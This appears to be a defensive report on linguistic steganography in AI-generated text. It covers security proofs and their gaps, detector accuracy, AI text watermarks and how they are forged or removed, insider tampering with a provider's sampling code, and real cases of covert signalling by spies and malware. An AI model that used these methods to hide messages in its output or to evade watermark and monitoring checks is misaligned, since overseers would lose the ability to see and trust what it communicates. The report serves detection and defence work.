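A defender can use the theorem to check a claim that hidden text is undetectable. A scheme that changes the column totals is not perfectly secure, even if its designers say it is. If the totals are exactly right, no analysis of the word choices can help the warden, who has to look for a mistake in Alice's assumptions instead.

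### What the proofs take for granted

The column totals come from Alice's model, while the warden compares her posts with the traffic he normally sees. Yan and Murawaki separate these two comparisons. The distance between real traffic and stego text is at most the distance between real traffic and the model, plus the distance between the model and stego text. Designers of provably secure schemes reduce the second distance to zero and leave the first to whoever builds the language model.

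Under a perfect scheme, a stego text is as easy to tell from normal traffic as anything else the model writes. If Alice has typed her own posts for years and then switches to Llama-2, a warden who recognises machine-written prose may notice the change, although he can't tell whether the posts hide anything. Cachin recognised this problem. Under his definition, an encrypted string is perfectly secure wherever innocent messages are also random strings, but he remarks that "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption".

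Even on an account where AI text is normal, Alice's version of the model may differ from the one other people use. Yan and Murawaki let their models choose from the whole vocabulary, so their texts can include words that a chatbot with a cut-off for unlikely tokens would never write. *STEALTH* (2026), a paper on mismatched hardware, notes that storing a model's numbers at lower precision changes its probabilities systematically. If Alice runs a version compressed to 4 bits per number on her laptop, her encoding may match that version's probabilities exactly and still differ from the full model's. A warden probably could not measure so small a difference, especially if he has to guess her prompts.

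Length is a more promising clue. Pang and Bai define security by comparing texts of the same length, and Yan and Murawaki's proof also matches lengths. A chatbot's reply normally ends when the model produces an end-of-text marker, which *STEALTH* counts as one of the tokens the model can choose. With range coding, a text can end as soon as the payload is complete, which happens when the values of −log₂ p for its tokens add up to roughly the message's length in bits. If Alice always sends 128 bits and stops there, all her posts will have totals near 128, while the totals for innocent replies would vary widely. A warden with the model and the prompts could calculate these totals and see the pattern. Alice can avoid this by letting the model finish its reply, so a defender should check whether her software does so.

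The texts also have to suit the account and the moment. Cachin's model allows for public knowledge such as news and weather, and "cold and overcast again today" would be a poor cover text during a heatwave. Hopper and colleagues treat the time of each message as part of the channel and warn that a warden might detect steganography from timing alone. Even if the text is well disguised, someone who posts only when she has a hidden message to send changes when her account normally posts.

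These guarantees all fail if the warden gets the key. The key also has to feed a good random number generator. Yan and Murawaki's security proof shows that anyone who could detect their scheme could also break the generator, so the proof doesn't cover a program that uses a weak one. An investigator who finds the key on Bob's phone, together with the model and the prompt, can decode the texts. A readable message is then strong evidence, though less so with Calgacus, whose key is a prompt. Norelli and Bronstein show that a sender under pressure could hand over a false prompt that turns the same text into a different, harmless message. Some false prompts give a message about as probable as the real one, so probability alone wouldn't reveal the false prompt.

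Finally, the proofs concern a watcher who sees only the texts. Proofs of this kind don't cover other evidence, such as the prompts and account records an AI provider has, or what an investigator might find on Alice's laptop.

### Rounding errors in "provably secure" schemes

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. When Ziegler, Deng and Rush introduced arithmetic coding for language models in *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2019), they noted that a simple implementation soon runs out of precision, so they used binary fractions of a fixed length instead.

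Yan and Murawaki illustrate the problem with a 16-bit message and a first token with probability 0.65. The scheme gives that token 42,599 of the 65,536 whole numbers in the range, so it picks the token with probability 0.650009. That error is trivial, but the range shrinks with every token. Once only ten numbers are left, a token with probability 0.65 can get six or seven of them, but not the 6.5 that would match its probability. Longer messages only delay the problem, because the range is always small by the end.

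They measured the average relative entropy per token that several schemes introduced on GPT-2. Dividing 1 bit by a scheme's average gives the length, in tokens, at which Cachin's bound allows a warden who never flags an innocent text to catch up to half the stego texts.

| Scheme | Relative entropy per token (bits) | Tokens until the total reaches 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| Meteor, unsorted | 0.042 | about 24 |
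| Arithmetic coding | 0.0020 | about 510 |
| Adaptive dynamic grouping | 0.00016 | about 6,250 |
| Range coding without the shifts | 0.000000000000017 | about 60 trillion |

Adaptive dynamic grouping, a 2021 method, sorts tokens into groups of nearly equal probability. Its distortion comes from groups whose probabilities aren't exactly equal, as in the 55-to-45 example, not from the computer's rounding.

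In plain range coding, the measured distortion is far too small for any warden to use, while Meteor's could matter within a single paragraph. Yan and colleagues list both Meteor and adaptive dynamic grouping as provably secure, but they record in the same table that both change the model's probabilities, so a defender can't rely on the label "provably secure". The distortion figures are also upper limits on what a warden could achieve. To get near them, he would need the model, the prompt and a good idea of how the program rounds, and hardware differences make Alice's exact probabilities hard for him to reproduce.

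Yan and Murawaki report a relative entropy of exactly zero for Discop, SparSamp, minimum entropy coupling and their own scheme. These zeros come from mathematical analysis of the methods. In their experiments, they used high-precision arithmetic because ordinary precision could cause errors. Someone else's program may use ordinary precision, so a defender who obtains the software should generate many texts with it and compare their word frequencies with the model's own.

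### What detectors achieve in the laboratory

Researchers usually test a scheme by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to sort texts into cover and stego. Yan and Murawaki generated 5,000 pairs of texts for each of three models, one text with a payload and one without, matched in length. They trained three classifiers based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The classifiers' accuracy against their own scheme and SparSamp ranged from 47.6 to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. If each test set held 1,000 texts, as their description suggests, accuracy would vary by about three percentage points either way by chance.

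Three people also judged a mixture of 250 stego and 250 cover texts. They were right 47.8% of the time for GPT-2, 46.6% for OPT-1.3b and 50.6% for Llama-2-7b. Models wrote all of the texts, so the results don't show whether people would notice that an account had started posting AI text.

The classifier results are consistent with the proofs but add little evidence. Training took about five minutes, and the batches were so large that each classifier received only a few dozen updates. Yan and Murawaki report no results for the same classifiers on a scheme with a known flaw, such as Meteor, which would have shown whether the classifiers could detect hidden text at all.

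Laboratory tests matter more for a scheme without a proof. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a scheme called RTMStega with 1,000 texts containing hidden messages and 1,000 without, all from the model Qwen2.5-7B. The hidden messages were news stories, film reviews and questions, and each test was repeated five times.

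| Detector | News | Film reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-FCN | 48.6% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| LSTMATT | 54.3% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| BiLSTMDENSE | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.2% |

Two of the three detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested scored above 50% on every kind of secret. This suggests that those two did better than guessing, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that none did. They acknowledge that they have not proved the scheme secure. A detector that is right 57% of the time is nearly useless on a single text. But if an account has posted 100 texts and either all or none of them hide something, a majority vote would be right about 92% of the time, assuming that the detector's errors are independent and that it is equally accurate on texts with and without hidden messages.

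A warden with the model and the prompt could probably do much better than the three detectors, which worked from the texts alone. Whenever the model is uncertain enough about the next token, RTMStega hides three bits by picking one of the eight most probable tokens. The encrypted bits are random, so it picks each of the eight equally often. Suppose the top token has 65% of their combined probability and the other seven have 5% each. RTMStega would still hide bits there, and it would pick the top token only one time in eight. The warden could check for this by counting how often each rank appears at such places.

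RTMStega's texts read well despite this. Jiang and colleagues chose its settings so that the texts' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, would match that of ordinary output. With Qwen, the average perplexity was between 5.5 and 5.8, against 5.6 for normal sampling. Averages can match even when the underlying frequencies differ, so good perplexity scores are not evidence that a scheme is undetectable. Yan and Murawaki make the same point about comparisons between schemes.

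Calgacus leaves a more visible trace, because its texts are on average less probable than the messages they hide. Norelli and Bronstein found that a reader given both can usually identify the original by checking which one a language model assigns a higher probability. The gap also appeared when they measured it with Phi-3, which did not generate the texts, so a warden may not need to know which model Alice used. But the warden normally has only the stego text, and its total probability is weak evidence by itself.

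Checking single words is a sharper test. Where the model gives one word a 95% probability of coming next, ordinary generated text uses a different word about once in 20 times. About 40% of the tokens in the *Economist* article were the model's first choices, so a Calgacus text hiding it would use a different word about 12 times in 20. Even a few dozen such places could be enough to tell the two apart, but the warden would have to reconstruct enough of the secret prompt to find them.

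In both classifier experiments, the detector also had thousands of labelled examples from the model and method under test, which defenders rarely have. Detectors tend to be less accurate on an unfamiliar model or method, because the text may lack the quirks they have learned to detect. For instance, a detector trained on RTMStega may have learned to look for an excess of low-ranked words, which wouldn't help against a scheme that keeps the model's probabilities. Detection research has also fallen behind. Yan and colleagues list only five of the 60 detection methods they reviewed as adaptable to large language models, and the five detectors that designers most often use to test new schemes date from 2019 and 2020.

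## Checking whether an AI company's watermark can carry a message

Without the key, detectors do little better than guessing against the best hiding schemes. But a company that watermarks its AI's text keeps the key and can check for the pattern. Claude and Gemini users now post watermarked text, so defenders need to know whether those users could hide their own messages in the watermark.

Malicious actors can send only a clumsy signal of one bit per post through an AI company's watermark, unless they control the key or the random draw, for example by running an open-weight model or working for the provider.

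### How the watermark in Claude works

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since that year, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the basic idea in 2022.

SynthID-Text picks each token in a small tournament. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities. It uses a secret key and the few preceding words to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, and these scores look random to anyone without the key. The software then adds the higher-scoring candidate to the text, or picks one at random if they tie.

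Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 1/2, and the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. The software writes "overcast" only if both of its draws are "overcast", which happens a quarter of the time, so it writes "grey" three times in four. The key's numbers change with the preceding words, and "overcast" gets the higher number as often as "grey" does, so over many texts both words keep their usual share.

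The pattern appears when someone with the key adds up the scores. For an even choice between two words, the scores differ half the time, and the winner then has a 1 in three cases out of four. The rest of the time the scores are equal and the tournament changes nothing. On average,

½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = 0.625,

so 62.5% of the words chosen this way score 1, compared with 50% in text written without the key. The published method runs several rounds for each token, which strengthens the pattern.

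If g of a text's T open choices score 1, the standard test is

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

With 100 open choices, the one-round version gives a z of about 2.5, which about one in 160 unmarked texts would reach by chance. With 400 open choices, z is about 5, which about one in 3.5 million would reach. The test needs only the text and the key, so the person checking doesn't have to know the prompt or run the model.

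Every's explainer has a 55-word example in which only eight words have a good substitute. In the marked version, seven of those eight words match the key, compared with four in the unmarked version. But an unmarked text would match at least seven out of eight about 3.5% of the time, so one short paragraph proves very little. The numbers are illustrative because Anthropic has not published its settings.

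### What a mark proves, and who can look for one

Anthropic lists several kinds of text in which its watermark is weak or missing. Short passages contain too few word choices to carry a strong mark. Factual passages and computer code often allow only one correct continuation, although comments in code leave some room. If Claude corrects only the grammar in an essay, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. Light editing probably leaves some of the mark in place, but replacing every word removes it.

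Claude chooses every word of a translation it writes, so the whole translation carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original. Finding the watermark therefore doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. The absence of a watermark shows even less, since a person or another company's model could have written the text.

Reported success rates for the test differ widely. In *WEAVEMARK* (2026), Park, Lee and colleagues set their detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts and found SynthID's mark in 98% of 50-token texts and 99% of 200-token texts. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a detection rate of only 20%, but its detector could also return "uncertain" and mostly did. Park and colleagues used a single cutoff with no "uncertain" category, which may explain much of the gap. Neither group tested Claude, so an investigator should ask Anthropic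 for its own error rates before relying on a result.

The public still cannot run the test. Anthropic announced a detection service in August 2026, but its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* described the service as a private preview in early December. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and universities, and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that must check their own output. Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) notes that AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys. An open detector would let anyone keep editing and retesting a text until the mark disappeared.

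### What an ordinary user can signal

An ordinary Claude user like Alice controls the prompt but doesn't have the key or the random draw. She can't tell which of two words the key favours, so she can't arrange the pattern. Claude's watermark is also zero-bit, so it has no room for a payload.

She could ask Claude for several versions of a post and publish whichever fits a rule she and Bob have agreed on. Anderson's computer that beeps at unsuitable sentences works the same way. The method would work equally well without a watermark.

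Alice could choose whether each post has a watermark by posting text from Claude for a 1 and writing the post herself for a 0. With a yes-or-no detector, Bob gets at most one bit per post, so a 64-bit message, or eight characters of plain text, takes at least 64 posts. Each post also has to be long enough to test.

Detection errors make the watermark a worse channel. Even with the detection and false-alarm rates that Park and colleagues measured for SynthID at 50 tokens, Bob would read all 64 posts correctly only about 38% of the time, assuming half of them carry a mark. Alice would need extra posts to correct the mistakes. Bob would also need access to the detector and would have to submit every one of Alice's posts to Anthropic. They could instead send one bit per sentence, without any detector, by making each sentence's length odd or even.

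### Watermarks that carry data

A multi-bit watermark can carry a payload. In a typical design, the software uses the key and the preceding words to choose one bit of the payload for each token and to split the vocabulary into two halves. It favours one half if that bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. To read the payload, the decoder repeats the choice of bit and the split at each token, then counts the token as a vote for 0 or 1 depending on which half it falls in.

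BiMark, a 2025 scheme, assigns each token to one bit of the payload. If it puts 32 bits into 200 tokens, each bit gets about six tokens. In tests, Park and colleagues decoded 93% of the individual bits correctly but only 21% of the messages, because one wrong bit makes the whole message wrong.

The paper's own scheme, WeaveMark, spreads each bit over more tokens and adds an error-correcting code, which doubles the number of bits in the text. The decoder also gives close votes less weight, since 100 to 99 is much weaker evidence than 100 to 0. It reads only 90.5% of the individual bits correctly, fewer than with BiMark, but the code corrects most of the errors.

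| Scheme | Payload | Length of text | Whole messages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiMark (2025) | 16 bits | 200 tokens | 83.0% |
| BiMark (2025) | 32 bits | 200 tokens | 20.8% |
| StealthInk (2025) | 16 bits | 200 tokens | 31.0% |
| WeaveMark (2026) | 16 bits | 50 tokens | 76.0% |
| WeaveMark (2026) | 32 bits | 200 tokens | 89.8% |
| WeaveMark (2026) | 64 bits | 500 tokens | 89.3% |

All of these results come from Park and colleagues, who used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and didn't edit the texts. Some developers instead report the share of individual bits recovered, which is more flattering than the share of whole messages. *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) hid 24 bits in 300 tokens and recovered 92% of the bits. If the errors were independent, the whole message would be correct only about 14% of the time. A defender who reads that a watermark is "92% accurate" should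 check whether the figure refers to bits or messages.

These rates are low compared with ordinary steganography. WeaveMark carries 64 bits in 500 tokens, or about 0.13 bits per token. At that rate, a 256-bit message would take about 2,000 tokens, while the best steganographic schemes needed 160 to 380 tokens with chat models.

A watermark can carry less of a message mainly because its reader usually doesn't know the prompt or the model's probabilities. Gilani, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *ARCMARK*, calculated the size of this reduction for a text in which every token is an even choice between two words. A reader who had the model and the prompt could recover a full bit per token, but one with only the key and the text could recover at most about 0.28 bits. In practice, their scheme put between 8 and 32 bits into texts of up to 300 tokens.

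In *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, Guo, Kann and colleagues (2026) raise that rate to 0.5 bits in a similar idealised case. Their software has access to the probabilities of several upcoming tokens before it chooses any of them, which is possible with diffusion language models because they work on a block of tokens together. They also designed the watermark to be very hard to detect without the key. But the reader has to know in advance how likely different texts are, which is less than full access to the model but more than a watermark's reader normally has. Their result is mostly theoretical, and they simulated it only on short texts.

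### What editing does to the payload

A multi-bit watermark is useful for tracing a text only if the payload survives normal editing. Park and colleagues took 200-token texts carrying 16-bit payloads and altered them in several ways.

| Change to the text | Whole messages recovered by WeaveMark |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| 20% of the text cut off | 98.4% |
| 10% of tokens replaced with synonyms | 81.8% |
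| 20% of tokens replaced with synonyms | 40.7% |
| Summarised to half the length | 80.3% |
| Translated into French and back | 36.6% |

Scattered edits do so much damage because the key's choices depend on the preceding words. WeaveMark uses the two preceding tokens, so one replaced word can spoil the votes at three places. Cutting off part of a text, by contrast, leaves the remaining words next to their original neighbours.

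Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, got much worse results. They put 32 bits into answers of 250 to 350 tokens, using their own scheme and six others. After 10% of the words were edited, almost no messages survived whole under any of the schemes. After GPT-5-mini paraphrased the answers, the decoders were barely better than guessing even at individual bits.

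Their payload was twice as long, which accounts for some of the difference. With 32 bits, WeaveMark's own recovery rate fell to 32% after 10% of the tokens changed. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a chat model answer questions at a fairly low temperature. Many of Park and colleagues' tests had a model continue a news article at a higher temperature, which leaves more choices open. Gloaguen and colleagues' set-up is closer to how people use chatbots, so it is the better guide to whether a message would survive in chatbot text.

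They also point out a problem for anyone who wants to use a payload as evidence. A decoder built on the assumption that every text carries a message will output one even for text with no watermark. A provider can guard against this by using part of the payload as a check. A random string passes k check bits about once in 2ᵏ times, so 16 check bits would let through about one unmarked text in 65,536 but leave only 48 bits of a 64-bit payload for data. Gilani and colleagues warn that a decoding error could link a text to the wrong user.

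### When the payload names the user

Whoever runs the watermarking software decides what message a multi-bit watermark carries. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) shows how a provider could use that control to secretly identify a user. In its example, Llama 2 writes an email for a student who wants to anonymously urge a professor to set an easier exam. The email contains the student's initials, "OZ", encoded in ten hidden bits.

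Zamir's software sends one symbol at a time, which can be a 0, a 1 or a backspace. The key gives each symbol its own stream of random-looking numbers, and the software picks words using the stream for the symbol it is sending. Someone with the key scores the words against all three streams and reads the symbol whose score first passes a set threshold. The software runs the same test while it writes, so it can detect when the wrong symbol has passed and send a backspace to delete it.

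Nobody without the key can feasibly tell these replies from the model's normal ones, even after sending it many prompts. Zamir suggests the payload could also be the time or the prompt. His scheme is not very robust to editing, so rewording the email would probably have protected the student.

This affects how far an outsider can trust Anthropic's statement that its watermark identifies no user. The statement fits the method the company describes, and no published evidence contradicts it. But Gloaguen and colleagues show how to build a multi-bit watermark on SynthID's method, and Zamir's proof means a hidden user number need not leave any trace in the text. Only someone who inspected the company's software and keys could confirm the statement. People who depend on anonymity have more reason to worry about a chatbot whose operator has made no such promise, or is under a government they are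 trying to avoid.

A multi-bit watermark could also give users a little control over the payload. If the mark contained an account number, Alice could signal to Bob by choosing which of her accounts to use. With eight accounts, she could send three bits per post, provided Bob could read the marks. A mark containing part of the prompt would be worse, because Alice could type her message into the prompt. Both Zamir and Gilani et al. mention the prompt as a possible payload. A provider can avoid the problem by including only data that the provider itself assigns and by restricting access to the decoder.

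### A private watermark on an open-weight model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also watermark its output. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains how to add SynthID-Text to an open model with keys of the user's choice, and how to train a detector for those keys. Companies have legitimate reasons to do this, such as recognising their own chatbot's text, so finding the software on a suspect's computer is weak evidence of misuse.

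Zamir describes how any watermark can carry a message if its owner has several keys. With 16 keys, Alice can send four bits by choosing which key to use for a post, and Bob tries all 16 to see which one matches. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys Bob has to try, and with it the risk that a wrong key matches by chance. For longer messages, it works better to split the message into small pieces, as the multi-bit schemes do.

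At that point Alice is doing ordinary steganography with watermarking software. She sends fewer bits per token than she would with a scheme designed for steganography, but Bob can read the message without the prompt or the model, and the message may survive a few edits. Anthropic's or Google's detector wouldn't help an investigator, because it checks for a different key. The EU's marking rules don't affect this channel either, because Alice doesn't need any company's watermark to use it.

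### An insider or intruder at the provider

The most serious threat is someone who can change the provider's software. An employee, or a hacker with the same access, could replace the random draw with one that hides a message of his choosing. Customers would have no reason to suspect the replies, because they would come from a trusted service. An accomplice could use the chatbot as an ordinary customer, ask it a question and decode the answer.

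Zamir raises a similar possibility for a model that runs offline inside an organisation and handles confidential files. Its harmless-looking replies could leak information to anyone who later sees them. A security team that checks only for files leaving the network would miss the leak.

Capacity still limits what an insider could steal. An accomplice without the company's model would have to read the payload as a watermark, using only the watermark key and the text. At WeaveMark's rate, an encryption key would fit into a few long replies, but a 100-gigabyte file, such as the weights of a large model, would take more than 6 trillion tokens.

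If the insider uses a scheme like Zamir's, nobody can find the payload by studying the replies, so the provider has to protect the software by limiting who can change the sampling code and the keys and by comparing the running version with the approved one. It could also record the random numbers used to generate a sample of replies, then regenerate those replies on a clean system. Any change in wording would be a reason to investigate, although small rounding differences between processors could also cause a few changes.

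An intruder who stole the watermark key but had no access to the software could test texts for the mark and forge it, but he couldn't put a payload into anyone else's replies.

### Forging a mark to blame a provider

Even without a hidden message, a forged watermark can mislead investigators about where a text came from. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes how somebody could insert hate speech into watermarked text so that the provider appears to have written it, damaging the provider's reputation.

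This works because most of the original words, and therefore most of the pattern, stay in place. A watermark that survives light editing will also survive light editing by a malicious actor. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) proposes using two marks together, one that survives changes and another that breaks when someone alters the text. If the detector finds only the first mark, the investigator knows that the wording has changed since the model produced it, which a single watermark cannot show.

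Researchers have also imitated watermarks without starting from a genuine text. In laboratory tests reported in *DITTO* (2025), a SynthID detector accepted forged text as authentic. *StealthInk* argues that forgery is harder when a watermark leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged, but SynthID can be set up to do this too. None of these experiments used Claude's watermark, whose settings and key are secret.

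If a disinformation operator writes a false story and has Claude translate it, the translation carries a genuine watermark, so he may not need to forge one. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested a similar method for legitimate use, in which a watermarked model rephrases existing texts. It worked well on Wikipedia articles and books and less well on code. Someone could rephrase a real leaked document this way and then cite the watermark as evidence that an AI had made it up.

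The public can't test for Claude's mark, so such tricks would mainly mislead the journalists, fact-checkers and officials who can. That could still be useful to an operator, because people are more likely to believe a false finding from a respected fact-checker than an anonymous accusation. Testers can avoid this by reporting only that Claude probably processed the text, since the mark doesn't show that Claude invented the story.

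### Removing a mark to pass as human

Reported removal rates for watermarks differ widely. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* reports that paraphrasing made SynthID's watermark undetectable in 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had found it. In *Vaporizer* (2026), the most successful rewriting method removed it only 14% of the time.

The two tests used different detectors and rewriting methods. In the forensic test, the detector found only a fifth of the marked texts before rewriting, so many of those may have been near the cutoff, where slightly weakening the watermark was enough to make it undetectable. The most effective rewriting method in *Vaporizer* was Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model that may keep more of the original wording than current chatbots do. *VOW* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of the watermarks it tested remained reliably detectable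 after paraphrasing. A defender should therefore assume that a determined user can remove a text watermark with a current model, but that people who make only a few changes often won't remove it.

Rewriting text with a second model may also replace one watermark with another. If the second model's company watermarks its output, the new version carries that watermark; otherwise, it has no watermark to detect.

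Removing a watermark helps disinformation operators only if a platform treats a missing mark as evidence that a person wrote the post. The watermark would then catch careless users while making the operators' posts look more trustworthy. Without such a policy, operators gain nothing from removal, because they could already get unmarked text from an open-weight model or write it themselves, and unmarked text looks like billions of other texts.

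## Deciding whether malicious users would choose this channel

Most people who want to communicate secretly have easier ways to do it than hiding a message in AI-generated text. This method makes sense mainly for a sender whose contact with the receiver would itself be incriminating, who has little information to send, and who can agree on a key and a model with the receiver beforehand. Some spies meet these conditions, but few criminals and hardly any disinformation operators do.

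### What else a sender could use

| Method | Hides the content | Hides that there is a message | Capacity | Survives editing | Set-up effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messenger | Yes | No | Whole files | Outsiders can't edit it unnoticed | Low: both people install an app |
| Agreed code words | Only while the code stays secret | Yes, if the phrase fits | Very low: 16 phrases give 4 bits | Often, if the meaning survives | Low, but the parties must agree on every meaning in advance |
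| Image steganography | Yes, if encrypted first | From viewers, but some schemes fail statistical tests | Thousands of bits per photo | Only if the scheme withstands compression | Medium: both need the same software and password |
| Invisible characters | Only if encrypted first | From readers, but not from software that inspects character codes | High | Poorly: a simple filter removes them | Low |
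| AI-generated stego text | Yes, if encrypted first | Yes, where AI text is normal | About 0.7 to 1.6 bits per token with the chat models tested | Poorly: one changed word can ruin the rest | High: key, model, settings and usually prompt must match |

An encrypted messenger is better than stego text in every respect except that it doesn't hide the contact between users. Code words hide that contact with almost no effort, but stego text can also carry short messages that weren't planned in advance.

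Someone with more data to send would do better with pictures or sound. Christian Schroeder de Witt, one of the researchers behind minimum entropy coupling, told Scientific American that his team's system could hide about 225 kilobytes in 30 seconds of AI-generated voicemail. The chat models in the table would need between 1.1 and 2.7 million tokens to hide the same amount.

### When the contact itself is the secret

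Whether a suspect would bother with steganography depends partly on what an investigator would learn from seeing that two people exchange encrypted messages. If they are members of a gang who already meet and phone each other, the investigator would learn very little. If one is a defence engineer and the other works for a foreign embassy, the contact alone could start an investigation.

The same is true when one of them is already under surveillance, like the known drug smuggler in Anderson and Petitcolas's example. It is also true where the law forbids encryption, so dissidents may want this technology as much as spies do.

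Sending a text with a hidden message privately would still reveal that the sender and recipient are in contact, so the sender has to post it publicly. The post needs to come from an account where AI-generated text would not stand out, such as a company's marketing account, rather than one that has never posted anything.

Steganography also increases the risk to a suspect if the police search their home. Millions of innocent people have an encrypted messenger on their phones, but a program for hiding messages, together with a key and a list of prompts, is much harder to explain.

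### Spies who leave messages in public

An intelligence service and its agent abroad fit these conditions best. Either can be the sender, and they benefit by never having to meet, telephone or write to each other.

The Russian agents whom the FBI arrested in June 2010 are a well-documented case of hiding messages in images. The Department of Justice's *Ten Alleged Secret Agents Arrested in the United States* (2010) announced ten arrests and charges against 11 people. Nine of the 11 are defendants in the department's *Sealed Complaint* (2010), in which the FBI agent Maria Ricci attributed the practice to "certain" members of the network. Popular accounts sometimes give the impression that all of them did it. Ricci's detailed evidence concerns two couples, in New Jersey and Boston, although the FBI also copied password-protected disks at a third couple's flat in Seattle.

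Moscow had supplied a program that was not commercially available. It encrypted each text before hiding it.

In Ricci's account, the FBI discovered the messages by secretly searching the New Jersey couple's flat under a court order in July 2005, not by studying pictures. Agents copied the disks and a hard drive, and photographed a piece of paper that turned out to contain the program's 27-character password. From the hard drive, they identified websites the couple had visited. They downloaded images from those sites and many others, ran the Russian program on them and recovered well over 100 readable text files.

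According to Gizmodo, the messages arranged meetings, cash drops and deliveries of laptops. Others may have been routine paperwork. A deleted message from the Boston couple's disks, which Ricci believed was a draft for this channel, lists expenses including $8,500 for rent and $1,230 for meals and gifts. The part she quotes is about 350 characters long, or 2,800 bits without compression. A chat model would need about 1,750 to 4,200 tokens to hide it, while a single photograph could hold it easily. Spies today might therefore use AI text to arrange meetings and still send their expense reports in a photograph.

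The network also used other channels. Moscow sent some agents coded bursts of data by short-wave radio, and one message from 2009 reminded the New Jersey couple to keep their receiver working. The Department of Justice's second *Sealed Complaint* (2010) concerns Anna Chapman and Mikhail Semenko, who used private wireless links between laptops. On about ten Wednesdays in the first half of 2010, FBI agents saw Chapman near the same Russian official. Once she sat in a coffee shop window while his minivan passed. On several of these occasions, the agents used a commercially available tool to detect two laptops joining a network of their own.

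Chapman's equipment then put her at risk. She told an undercover FBI agent posing as a Russian consulate employee that everything was fine "apart from connection", and gave him her laptop for repair. Stego text could create a similar risk if an update changed Bob's copy of the model, because he would need another way to tell Alice.

### Instructions to a network of fake accounts

Someone who runs a disinformation campaign might want to tell hundreds of fake accounts what to amplify and when. The accounts could be run by automated programs or hired people, and hidden messages would let the organiser direct them without sending private messages that lead back to him.

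Capacity is not an obstacle, because a post of one or two sentences could carry a hidden instruction to amplify a particular post at a particular hour. Identifying one of 1,000 posts takes about 10 bits, and specifying an hour of the day takes about 5. Adding a 16-bit check to tell instructions from ordinary posts brings the total to about 31 bits, which would require between 20 and 47 tokens of text.

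Hiding instructions in AI-generated text is of doubtful benefit to someone running a network of accounts. If one person controls all the accounts from one computer, there is no message to hide. If he hires hundreds of people, each of them needs the key, and anyone who is careless or changes sides can expose every past instruction. An encrypted group chat has a similar weakness but is far easier to set up.

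The accounts' behaviour also stays visible when their instructions are hidden. If 200 accounts repost the same article within ten minutes, a platform can see the pattern without knowing how they received the order. Some networks have also succeeded without being very subtle. *The Art of Social Bots* (Latah, 2019) describes a Syrian network whose posts included a peculiar hashtag of three random letters. Even so, 237 human accounts retweeted one of its opinion posts.

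### Commands to malware

Malicious software on a victim's computer usually needs to contact the attacker who controls it, and defenders look for connections to servers they know to be hostile. If the attacker leaves instructions on a popular website, the infected computer's visits to that site look like those of millions of other computers.

The espionage group Turla, which has long targeted governments and diplomats, used Instagram this way. WeLiveSecurity (2017), the news site of the security company ESET, reported that a malicious Firefox extension checked the comments under a photo on Britney Spears's official account. The extension computed a number from each comment and looked for one that gave 183. The matching comment included the words "make loveid to her, uupss". Invisible characters in the comment marked seven visible ones, which spelled out the end of a shortened web address.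 The odd spelling "loveid" supplied one of the seven.

The comment contained only the address of the server that issued commands. Turla could use that server to run programs on the victim's computer, copy files to and from it, and list the contents of its folders. The web address received only 17 visits in February 2017, around the time of the comment, so ESET's researchers thought it might have been a test.

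Seven characters of this kind hold about 42 bits. A chat model could hide that many in 26 to 63 tokens of fluent text, which would look much better than Turla's comment, but the malware would then need a language model to decode them. Even at 4 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes, and a victim might well notice a download that large. A much smaller model would write worse text. A method like Anderson's, which derives one bit from each sentence, needs no model for decoding, but the comment would have to be 42 sentences long.

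Better hiding would also stop helping once defenders had a copy of the malware. ESET's researchers found the comment because the extension contained the rule for recognising it. Malware that decodes stego text also has to contain or obtain the key, so an analyst with a copy can usually decode the same messages.

Malware owners often care more about preventing the removal of their instructions than about hiding them. Latah describes Flashback, a program that attacked Apple computers and searched Twitter for a hashtag it had generated itself. Any account could post the instruction, so Twitter had no single account to close. GlassWorm, which spread through extensions for the programming tool Visual Studio Code in 2025, found its next files using the Solana blockchain, a public record of cryptocurrency transactions. SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With ‘GlassWorm’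 Malware* reports that its operators used the blockchain to prevent takedowns.

The GlassWorm attackers hid malicious code in text by writing it in invisible Unicode characters, so a programmer who opened the file would not see it. ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025) lists three infected extensions with more than 10,000 downloads between them. The extensions stole account details and cryptocurrency.

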